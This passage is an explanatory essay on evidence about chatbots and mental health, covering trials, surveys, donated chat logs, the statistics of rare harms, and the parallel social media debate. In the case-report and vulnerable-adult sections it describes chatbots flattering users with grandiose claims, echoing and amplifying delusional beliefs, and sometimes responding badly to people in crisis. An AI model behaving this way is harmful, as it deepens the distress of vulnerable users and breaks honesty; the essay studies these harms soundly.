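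The earlier analysis had adjusted for how long people talked each day, but that was itself affected by whether they were assigned text or voice. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2. At six minutes a day, for example, the adjusted analysis compares text users who are unusually talkative for their group with voice users who are typical of theirs. These people may differ in ways unrelated to the voice, so the adjustment loses some of the balance between groups that randomization created.

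Both versions report that people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. In the first, heavier users were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot. Although these findings come from a trial, they are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to talk for longer. A participant whose marriage broke up in the second week might have turned to ChatGPT more and been lonelier by the fourth, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for that. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier.

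*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a smaller trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games as a comparison group. It reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people.

Companies can run trials of this kind themselves. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had personal details about the user, taken from a questionnaire or earlier conversations. Feelings of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had these details. The trial measured attitudes to advice and disclosure, which are only loosely related to mental health. But in a two-day pilot, the team noticed that the model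 sometimes made conversations more emotionally intense, and they rewrote its instructions before the main trial.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

The evidence of benefit is strongest for chatbots that researchers built as treatment. The best-known trial tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College trained on simulated therapy sessions written by experts. According to Psychiatric News (2025), the team enrolled 210 adults who reported significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. It gave 106 Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks and optional use for another four. The other 104 went on a waiting list. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reported that depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group after four weeks and by 2.6 points on the waiting list, a difference of more than 0.8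 standard deviations. The effect on anxiety was almost as large.

People did better with Therabot than while waiting, but this comparison can't show why. Daily prompts, the expectation of getting better and the feeling that somebody is taking an interest may each help, and the waiting group had none of them. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help because they know treatment is coming. To find out whether the therapy itself mattered, researchers would have to compare Therabot with something equally engaging, such as an ordinary chatbot. Staff also supervised Therabot's conversations, so the trial is weak evidence about how an unsupervised assistant would affect a person with depression.

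*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial at several institutions in which loneliness fell over a semester among people who used an AI program. It also fell in a comparison group that received nothing, presumably because its members were settling in and making friends. Loneliness fell faster in the AI group, and that group's positive feelings also improved, but without the comparison group, researchers would have credited the program with the whole decline.

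Other trials have found smaller effects than the Therabot trial did. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools studies of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In ten studies with 1,301 participants, depression scores were 0.40 SD lower with the chatbot than without it, although results varied considerably between studies. In eight studies with 1,161 participants, the effect on anxiety was 0.03 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. A company advertising a chatbot for anxiety could cite the Therabot trial, but it would have to explain why the pooled result is so different.

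These trials also give little reassurance about harm, because many researchers did not report it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) examined 171 trials of mental health apps of all kinds and found that only 55 reported adverse events. In 13 groups that used an app, 6.7% of participants got worse. Some of them would have got worse anyway, so this figure does not measure how often apps cause harm.

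In a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry*, Hua and colleagues classified 160 studies of mental health chatbots published between 2020 and 2024. Among the studies of chatbots built on large language models, 16% tested whether symptoms improved, while 77% were still at an early stage of validation. Across all types of chatbot, 47% of studies tested efficacy. The 16% figure is often cited in this debate as the share of interventions that have had rigorous efficacy testing, but it is a share of published studies, not of products on sale, and it doesn't show how many of the chatbots worked.

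### Surveys, follow-up studies and usage records

Outside trials, researchers have often found that people who turn to chatbots for company are lonelier, as Gallup did in its survey of young people. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found an association in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness. Ibrahim and colleagues mention surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but say the direction of the link is unclear.

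Following the same people over time helps somewhat, because researchers can see which change came first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and then surveyed them again about a year later, a far longer period than any of the trials of general-purpose chatbots covered. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, probably because these users had less contact with other people. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and those who dropped out may have been the ones who had lost interest in the chatbot or the ones who were doing worst. The first survey also asked for a single main reason for using the chatbot, while the second asked people to rate several reasons, so it is harder to tell whose use for companionship had really continued.

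Other observational studies have found benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper about testing how chatbots handle attachment, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. The findings may conflict partly because of timing, since a chatbot conversation can relieve loneliness in the short term but replace human contact that would have helped later.

Surveys of chatbot dependence also have a measurement problem. In one study that Diel and colleagues describe, 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence. But researchers mostly adapt questionnaires about smartphone or internet addiction, or write their own, and nobody has checked the results against clinicians' assessments. Some questionnaires also fail to distinguish practical reliance, such as being unable to write an email without ChatGPT, from emotional reliance, such as being unable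 to sleep without saying good night to it.

Usage records don't depend on users' memories. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, though that is still a lot of messages among hundreds of millions of users. Like OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in distress, these records don't show what happens to users after a conversation ends.

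Psychiatric services could fill some of that gap, since they see what happens to people afterwards. But *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, notes that estimates of chatbot use among patients are largely missing. Without them, a clinic that sees ten patients whose delusions involve a chatbot can't tell whether ten is more than it should expect, given how many of its patients use one.

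### Case reports and donated chat logs

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, mentions that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year. The number depends on which families contacted a reporter, so it is very weak evidence of how common such crises are. Individual cases can still show what is possible. For example, one transcript in which a chatbot helps a user plan a suicide would refute a company's claim that its product never does so.

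Chat logs are better evidence than a family's recollections because they preserve what each side wrote and in what order. In the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, the Stanford researchers found that chatbots readily made grandiose claims about their users. Most of the people whose thinking became delusional believed the chatbot was sentient and formed a strong attachment to it. This is a useful clue because a developer could change how a chatbot answers questions about its own feelings and see whether fewer conversations follow this pattern.

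But all 19 people had reported harm, and thousands of others may have received the same flattery without being harmed. The logs alone also can't establish what caused the harm. A doctor who suspects that a drug has caused a rash can stop the drug, see whether the rash clears, and sometimes try the drug again. Similarly, if a user's delusion faded within days of leaving the chatbot and returned when the conversations resumed, that would be fairly strong evidence that the conversations were a cause in that user's case. The evidence would be weaker if the user had also started medication in the same week, as often happens after a crisis.

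There is also case evidence that taking a chatbot away can harm users. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot that its operator shut down. Some compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Like the cases of the 19 people in the Stanford study, these interviews can show that a harm is real but not how many people would suffer it.

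### Counting harms in the reviews

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers and identified 22 types of harm, but they are careful not to claim that researchers have demonstrated these harms. They drew the list from the 32 purely conceptual papers in their collection and counted how many mentioned each type, so it is a good guide to what people worry about. Thirteen papers mentioned data security and privacy, and twelve mentioned false information. Some of the other types, including "rogue AI" and an oversupply of chatbots, came from a single article.

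The other 87 papers mostly provide weak evidence about causes. Eighteen of the 29 papers on using chatbots for mental health support tested replies to invented or standardized messages, which can identify bad replies but not their effect on patients. Of the 36 papers on dependence, 19 were surveys that looked for correlations at one point in time, and only one was an experiment. Six of the seven papers on psychosis were theoretical. The most convincing experiments found that people who let chatbots do their thinking performed worse on the next task, which is more a concern for education than for psychiatry.

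Diel and colleagues searched for papers only up to November 2025, so their review doesn't include the trials from 2026. They also left out papers mainly about benefits, and they warn against using the review to conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits. They add that randomized trials of harm are often unethical, which is true of any trial that would expose people with psychosis to a chatbot likely to make them worse. However, Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues have since shown that randomized trials of harm related to loneliness and attachment are possible with ordinary volunteers.

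JCOTS concluded in August 2026 that there is little evidence of general, population-level causal links between chatbot design and emotional harm. That is a fair summary for suicide and delusions, but it is too sweeping for milder outcomes. When researchers changed only how warm or agreeable a chatbot was, attachment and social satisfaction changed as a result. The commission still recommended legislation, partly to make companies release information that would provide the missing evidence.

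John Torous, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the scoping review, has given a more basic reason for the gap. According to the National Academy of Medicine, he noted that researchers have no agreed list of harms caused by AI and no standard ways to measure them. If one team counts any mention of suicide as an adverse event and another counts only hospital admissions, nobody can combine their results.

### Average users, vulnerable adults and minors

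The trials show that, over a month, a chatbot's manner affects how attached the average adult becomes but has little or no effect on average depression or anxiety. They also give some reason to think that everyday use of an assistant makes people slightly lonelier. Such effects may plausibly accumulate. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, although hours of use per day made no difference. But the researchers could not assign how long people had held an account, and early adopters may differ from everyone else. These trials don't show what several years of use does.

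Vulnerable adults, such as people with psychosis, severe depression or suicidal thoughts, have more at stake, and the evidence about them is mixed. A supervised chatbot built for therapy can relieve symptoms of depression, at least compared with waiting. General-purpose chatbots sometimes respond badly to people in crisis. They might also plausibly worsen a delusion through a feedback loop, an account that Diel and colleagues attribute to Dohnány and others. In this account, the chatbot agrees with a belief, the user restates it with more confidence, and the chatbot adapts to the stronger version. The agreement feels like a second opinion, although the chatbot is largely repeating what the user said. Researchers have not established how often this happens or whether it changes the course of an illness. Results from ordinary volunteers can't settle the matter either. Kirk's narrow interval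 around zero describes a cross-section of British adults, few of whom would have psychosis.

Researchers have studied minors less than any other group, even though legislators mention them most. The trials by Kirk, Ibrahim, Fang and the Therabot team enrolled only adults, so they provide no direct evidence about minors. In a study of Danish high school students, those who used chatbots for social support were lonelier and had less support from other people than those who didn't, and loneliness and low mood were among their reasons for starting a conversation. Teenagers who wrote in online forums about relying too much on Character.AI described lost sleep, falling grades and relapses after trying to stop, though people who post in such forums have usually noticed a problem already.

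In the most informative study of minors, Diel and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots at the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that the effect runs mainly from distress to dependence. A company could fairly cite this against the claim that chatbots make teenagers anxious or depressed, but it would be a weak defense. If teenagers who are already anxious or depressed are more likely to become dependent on chatbots, then the users most exposed to a chatbot's mistakes are also the least able to cope with them.

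Parents also worry that a child who confides in a chatbot will get less practice at making friends and settling quarrels. The worry is reasonable because a chatbot seldom takes offense and never needs an apology. Among the 32 conceptual papers, Diel and colleagues found one that made this argument, and it offered no data.

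## Why rare and gradual harms are hard to prove or rule out

A month-long trial with a few thousand volunteers can show whether a warmer chatbot makes people more attached to it, but it can show hardly anything about suicide, because almost none of the volunteers would die that way in a month. Kirk and colleagues followed 2,028 adults for four weeks. If suicide were as common among them as in the United States, at about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, about one in 46 trials of that size and length would record a suicide. Even if the chatbot doubled the risk, about 96% of such trials would record none. Neither a critic who had to prove harm nor a company that had to prove safety could do so with such a trial.

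### What a trial with no serious events can rule out

If none of the *n* participants in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

The rule comes from finding the largest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events. If each person has a probability *p* of the event, the chance that none of *n* people has it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the risk.

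The trial by Fang and colleagues had 981 participants. If a trial of that size recorded no serious events, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, which would be up to three million of ChatGPT's billion users. Lowering that upper limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 participants with no serious events, and would still allow 10,000 cases among a billion users.

A trial may also find no harm because researchers did not look for it. For example, a trial that measures only loneliness will not detect psychosis, no matter how many participants develop it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

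### How many people a trial needs

The rule of three is little use for suicide in a large trial, because some participants will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. At the ordinary American rate, about 42 out of 300,000 people would die this way in a year. Researchers therefore have to compare two groups, or arms, to see whether one does worse. They usually aim for 80% power, meaning that a trial would detect a real effect of the expected size four times out of five, and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists.

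For an average score, such as loneliness, the number of people needed in each arm is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² ≈ 15.7/*d*²,

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. A difference of 0.1 SD needs about 1,570 people per arm. Half that difference needs four times as many people.

For an event that happens to a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other, the number is

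*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Suppose a chatbot raised annual suicide deaths from 14 to 21 per 100,000. To detect that increase in a trial, researchers would need to follow about 560,000 people per arm for a year. They would expect about 78 deaths in one arm and 118 in the other, so the result would depend on a difference of about 40 deaths. If the chatbot raised the rate by only 10%, they would need nearly 12 million people per arm. Yet among a billion users whose suicide rate otherwise matched the American rate, a 10% increase would mean 14,000 more deaths a year.

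Even a completed trial might not help an injured family much. If the chatbot raised deaths among its users from 14 to 21 per 100,000, it would account for a third of them. The statistics alone would then suggest that any one of these deaths would probably have happened anyway, which wouldn't meet a "more likely than not" standard. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) cites a review of 31 American toxic injury cases in which judges increasingly referred to a doubling of risk as a possible threshold, although the practice was not yet widespread. A product could therefore kill thousands of people, and each family would still need evidence beyond statistics, such as a transcript, to prove its case.

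### What proxy outcomes gain and lose

Researchers can avoid these enormous trials by measuring a proxy outcome, something more common that they think leads to the harm. Suppose 4% of people think seriously about suicide in a given year and a chatbot raises this to 6%, the same 50% increase as before. A trial would need only about 1,860 people per arm to detect it.

But the proxy, reported suicidal thoughts, can be a poor guide to how many people die by suicide. A chatbot might look dangerous by this measure because it encourages people to speak openly, so that more of them admit to suicidal thoughts even though no more of them die. Another might look safe because the number of people with such thoughts stays the same, even though it tells a few of them how to act on those thoughts.

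Averages can also hide rare harms. If one user in 1,000 got worse by three standard deviations (SD), which would be a disaster for that person, and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.003 SD. Researchers would need about 1.7 million people per arm to detect that change. They would do better to count the people who got much worse, using a cutoff set beforehand.

### Existing distress and self-chosen doses

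A company's records already cover millions of people, but those people chose to use the chatbot, and their reasons for choosing it may also affect their risk of harm. Hammad and colleagues, who work in the drug industry, describe the same problem with antidepressants. Doctors prescribe them to depressed people, who are already at higher risk of suicide, so the drugs can appear to cause suicides that the depression caused. Drug safety researchers call this confounding by indication.

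Comparing chatbot users with non-users can be very misleading if depressed people are more likely to use chatbots. Suppose that 100,000 people in a population of a million are depressed, and that 40% of them and 10% of the others confide in a chatbot. Suppose also that 1% of the depressed people and 0.1% of the others go to the hospital for self-harm each year, whether or not they use one. Among the 130,000 users, 490 would go to the hospital, or 0.38%. Among the 870,000 non-users, 1,410 would go, or 0.16%. The users' rate would be more than twice as high even though the chatbot had no effect on self-harm.

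A researcher who knew which people were depressed could compare depressed users with depressed non-users, and the difference would disappear. But medical records leave out people who have never seen a doctor, and many who turn to a chatbot may be among them. Confounding can also hide harm. If a chatbot's users were mostly healthy people with jobs and friends, they might do better than non-users even if the chatbot made some of them worse.

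Knowing that someone used a chatbot before a harm appeared doesn't always help establish the cause. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a patient who takes a painkiller for chest pain and then has a heart attack. The painkiller came first, but the pain was an early symptom of the heart attack. Similarly, a man's nights of excited conversation with a chatbot may be an early symptom of a manic episode, whether or not the chatbot contributed to it.

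Users also choose how much they use a chatbot. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants averaged from about one minute of ChatGPT a day to nearly 28, and because they chose how long to spend, the link between heavy use and loneliness was only a correlation. Kirk and colleagues instead assigned people chatbots with different levels of warmth, and attachment peaked with the moderately warm versions. A trial that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed that peak.

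### Slow harms and changing products

Suppose a chatbot makes its users lonelier by 0.01 SD each month. A one-month trial would need about 157,000 people per arm to detect this. After a year, the difference would be 0.12 SD, and about 1,090 people per arm would be enough, but participants would have more time to drop out.

Taking the chatbot away for a while is quicker, but it measures the effect of a short break, not of long use. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, imagine testing a language-learning app by having longtime users stop for a week. They would forget very little, and a careless researcher might conclude that the app had taught them very little. Harm from a chatbot may likewise persist after people stop using it, so the two-week ChatGPT break that Zhao's team studied can't show that years of use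 left mood unchanged. Much of the argument by Bak-Coleman and colleagues concerns users who influence each other over a network, which matters less for private conversations with a chatbot, but this point applies equally well.

Conversational AI products change while researchers are still studying them. Transluce, a research organization that tests AI systems, evaluated 77 model variants from several companies, all released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found that newer models responded much better to simulated users in obvious crisis, though they still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. If a three-year study found that a 2024 model was harmful, the company could reply that it had already replaced the model. A reassuring study of the old model also wouldn't prove that the new one was safe. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying a feature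 that outlasts any one model, such as warmth or memory of past conversations.

### What a company could fix

A company could remove several of these obstacles by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a chatbot that differ in a feature such as flattery. Users who were already distressed would then be split about evenly between the versions. A trial with 1.1 million people would involve only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users. The company could run both versions for a year to look for slow harms, while still correcting dangerous replies in each.

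A developer could influence how much people use its chatbot, for example by offering a daily time limit to a random group. It could then compare everyone who was offered the limit, including those who ignored it, with everyone who wasn't. Comparing only the people who accepted the limit would reintroduce confounding, because they may already have been worried about their use.

Experiments that compare versions of a chatbot would show no difference between two versions that were equally harmful. They also need users' consent and a way to help people who get worse. A user who dies or goes to the hospital may disappear from a company's records, so someone would have to link those records to health or death registers, with strict privacy protection, to find out what happened.

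Sharing data would solve fewer problems than randomizing features, because it would not remove confounding. It would still be a considerable improvement, since outside researchers could see actual conversations and usage times and check the company's analysis. In *The fight to keep big tech in check*, a 2025 Nature column about social media and smartphones, the psychologist Amy Orben describes having to rely on people's own estimates of their time online. Those estimates can't show which content or design features caused harm.

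Companies can share some data, since OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how real users seek mental health support. European law may soon require more. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Vetted researchers will then be able to request data to study systemic risks, including risks to mental well-being. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. They think its chat function may count as a "related system", but the question is open, and it matters because a user who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce may never trigger a web search.

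### The cycle of late evidence

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Science, 2025), Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias argue that digital technologies have outpaced the researchers who assess them, and that these delays reinforce each other. A University of Cambridge summary describes the cycle. Companies spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to independent scientists with little money or data. Good causal evidence then arrives too late for governments to use. Without it, governments struggle to regulate, so companies have even less reason to pay for research.

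Grant sizes and trial costs support part of this account. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, criticize OpenAI for offering mental health researchers grants of $5,000 to $100,000, when the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. Paying participants $40 a week, as Zhao's team did, would cost about $500,000 for a four-week trial with two arms of 1,570 people each. That is five times OpenAI's largest grant, before any other costs. Matias and Epps propose that AI companies give 3–5% of their research budgets to independent safety science.

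Some trials have been run despite this cycle. OpenAI staff helped run the trial by Fang and colleagues, and a government institute helped run the larger one by Kirk and colleagues. But both lasted only four weeks, so the question of rare and gradual harms remains unresolved, as we would expect from the cycle.

Orben and Matias propose registries where the public can report harms, much as people report polluted waterways. Officials could also add information about AI to existing records, such as death registers. Reports would reveal suspected harms sooner, but like other case reports, they couldn't show how common the harms were.

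Their other main proposal is "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts, affected people or members of the public would decide how much evidence is needed before anyone tests a remedy, so that researchers could study the harm and the remedy at the same time. If a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret, the panel would require less evidence. The company would then gain less by withholding data, but it would not have to prove that its product causes no harm.

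### Would a lower threshold produce false alarms?

A looser test for harm catches more real harms but also raises more false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 suspected harms are real. A strict test that detects half of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others would give five true alarms and four or five false ones. If the test were loosened until it wrongly flagged 20% of the others, it would give about eight true alarms and 18 false ones. It would miss about two real harms instead of five, but more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

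Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Each alarm from the looser test would have about a 31% chance of being real. By the earlier formula, that would justify a measure only if the loss from taking it needlessly were less than about 44% of the loss from ignoring a real harm. A trial of break reminders with a few thousand volunteers would easily meet that condition, but withdrawing a companion chatbot from millions of people might not. Orben and Matias would lower the threshold for testing remedies, so the objection does little to weaken their proposal. However, their proposal doesn't support banning a product on the same evidence.

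Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes an idea from Orben and Matias for a list of possible harms, which would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. Reporters and lawyers might treat a listed harm as proven. Hammad and colleagues warn that media attention and lawsuits can increase reports of harm, so a false alarm could lead to reports that seem to confirm it.

In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) warn that policies built on overstated evidence may fail, cause harm of their own and erode trust in science. They compared three prominent American reports on social media and teenagers' mental health and found that less than 1% of the sources overlapped, although the reports drew on similar types of research. Two panels deciding quickly about chatbots could easily reach different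 answers because they read different studies. A panel should therefore publish the list of studies it used along with its decision, and set a date to review that decision.

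## Social media: release first, prove harm later

Facebook spread through American colleges between 2004 and 2006, and nobody had to show beforehand how it would affect students' minds. Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok later reached children without such a requirement. Anyone who suspected harm had to find the evidence, mostly without the companies' records. American plaintiffs also had to get around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which shields online companies from liability for what their users post. In March 2026, two juries found that social media companies had harmed young people. By then, governments had begun to set age limits, although researchers still disagreed about how much harm social media does.

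### What has to be proved, and how strongly

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the researcher Zachary Rausch, both of New York University, make the case against social media companies in the World Happiness Report, an annual study of well-being. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) separates two questions. The first is whether the product is safe, meaning that ordinary use neither substantially raises young people's risk of mental illness nor regularly exposes them to serious direct harm. The second is whether social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression during the 2010s, which is harder to answer because it concerns whole populations over many years.

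They offer seven lines of evidence on safety. Three are testimony from young people, the adults around them, and company insiders and documents. The other four are one-time surveys, surveys that follow the same people over time, trials in which people cut down on social media, and natural experiments, which compare places that got fast internet at different times.

Some of this evidence concerns harms other than depression. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. In 2022, Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer direct harms like these. By their definition, such harms could make the product unsafe even if it never made anyone depressed, so someone who doubts that social media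 causes depression still has to address these other harms.

They ask readers to apply the "more likely than not" standard used in civil courts. They argue that a false alarm would do little harm, because children would just wait until 16 to open an account, while false reassurance would mean that millions suffer illness and abuse. But if false reassurance is that much worse, the earlier formula supports an even lower standard.

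In *Why Some Researchers Think I’m Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, Haidt had earlier accused skeptics of demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt, which he equated with the usual statistical test in scientific journals. The two standards are quite different, since in the earlier example of 100 suspected harms, nearly half of those that passed a strict test were false alarms. But one skeptic, Aaron Brown, did demand very strong evidence, refusing to trust any field of research in which the odds ratios were below three.

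Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, disputes both the probability that social media harms children and the assumption that an unnecessary ban would do little damage. According to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, Odgers argues that bans will push children into less regulated parts of the internet and relieve platforms of responsibility. Odgers would rather tax the platforms to pay for school counselors, drop-in centers and digital mental health services. If bans do have those effects, their harm goes beyond making children wait a few years for an account.

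### Small correlations and doubled risks

The two sides often describe similar data very differently. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. Among girls, the heavy users' risk was 2.65 times that of the light users. Skeptics cite a 2019 study by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of more than 350,000 adolescents. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* recounts that digital technology use explained only 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did.

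Girls who use social media heavily can have twice the risk of depression even if heavy use explains very little of the variation in who is depressed. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 girls are heavy users, and that 40 of them are depressed, compared with 80 of the other 800. The heavy users' risk is 20%, twice the others' 10%. But most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed girls are not heavy users, so the correlation is only about 0.12 (on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Heavy use therefore explains about 1.5% of the variation, which is the square of the correlation. If the whole difference in risk were causal, heavy use would still account for 20 of the 120 cases of depression, and those cases are plainly worth preventing.

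The size of the correlation also depends on what researchers combine. A 2022 review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and a broad measure of well-being. Haidt and Rausch point out that the same review found 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge also reanalyzed Orben and Przybylski's data, looking only at girls and social media, and found a correlation of about 0.20.

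That reanalysis also left out controls for some psychological variables, and it is hard to say whether it should have. If social media lowers a girl's self-esteem, adjusting for self-esteem would hide part of the harm. But if girls with low self-esteem turn to social media, leaving out the adjustment would confound the result. A correlation of 0.20 can't show whether the low self-esteem or the social media use came first.

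Studies that follow the same children over time also conflict. Odgers has tracked thousands of 10-to-14-year-olds since 2008 and says that depressed girls use social media more, but that use does not seem to predict later depression. University of Manchester researchers surveyed 25,600 British pupils once a year from 2021 to 2023. They found that pupils who went above their own usual level of use did not have more emotional difficulties a year later. Platformer notes that a yearly survey would miss a girl who had a terrible spring and recovered by autumn.

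Haidt and Rausch cite other studies in which heavy use did predict later symptoms, including one of 6,595 American adolescents. They also dispute Odgers's reading of three studies she had cited as evidence that symptoms predict later use. The Manchester result is good evidence against a large, lasting effect of hours online on the average pupil, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a particular girl whose feed fills up with posts about starving herself.

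### Trials of cutting down

Haidt and Rausch rely heavily on an analysis of 32 randomized trials with 5,544 participants, in which cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. An earlier analysis of 27 studies by the psychologist Chris Ferguson found an average benefit of 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Ferguson concluded that the trials undermine claims of causation. But that interval includes 0.19, the benefit for depression in the other analysis, so the two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them.

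Other researchers divided Ferguson's studies by the length of the break. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 SD, while longer ones made them feel better by 0.156 SD. Withdrawal is a plausible explanation, since people may miss their phones for a few days before they benefit. But analysts who divide a set of studies after seeing the results can often find a division that favors their view. A new trial with a preregistered comparison of short and long breaks would be more convincing.

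Haidt and Rausch also estimate that two weeks of reduced use could lower the rate of clinical depression among young adults by about a third. They start from a well-being questionnaire with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD, the average well-being benefit in the trials, would reduce that to about 5%. So a small average change can move many people across a cutoff. But the estimate assumes that the most depressed people improve as much as everyone else, which the trials do not establish.

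Participants in these trials know they are cutting down, and many will have heard that it should make them happier, which may bias their answers. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made a similar objection to its own research. In 2020 it had a random group of users leave Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Its worry about bias was reasonable, but it could have designed a better trial instead of stopping. The results came out in November 2025, when school districts obtained the documents in a lawsuit.

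Odgers argues that no study has tested whether removing social media improves teenagers' mental health. The trials Haidt and Rausch cite come close, but most enrolled young adults and asked individuals to cut down while their friends kept using it. In a study led by Leonardo Bursztyn, college students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram, but would have paid to quit if most others on campus quit too. A trial on individuals may therefore miss much of the benefit of everyone stopping together. It would also miss the harm Odgers expects if teenagers respond to a ban by all moving to a worse site.

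### The same uncertainty under two burdens

Official reports disagree as well. In the World Happiness Report chapter after Haidt and Rausch's, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski examined the articles behind three American reports on teenagers and social media. Of 355 articles on the subject, only 17% used methods that could plausibly support a causal claim, and 82% studied social media or screen time in general without naming a platform.

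The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, and cautioned against strict age limits. The US Surgeon General concluded that the research did not show social media to be sufficiently safe, and called for limits on children's access. Both conclusions can be true, but the National Academies put the burden of proof on those who allege harm, while the Surgeon General put it on those who claim safety.

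Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski also found more serious problems than differences in emphasis. For example, the American Psychological Association supported its claim that endless scrolling is particularly risky for the young by citing a study of self-control in Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media. The claim may still be true, but readers who trusted the citation would think researchers had tested it. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski suggest that reports state what evidence would change their authors' minds, and that organizations recruit authors who disagree. They accept that governments have to act without complete information, so their criticism is a reason to describe the evidence honestly, not to delay action.

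### Age limits and listed features

Governments have begun setting age limits for social media while researchers still disagree about its harms. Australia raised the minimum age for an account to 16 in 2025. Platformer lists Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, France, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Slovenia among the other countries that have enacted limits or are preparing them, usually at 15 or 16.

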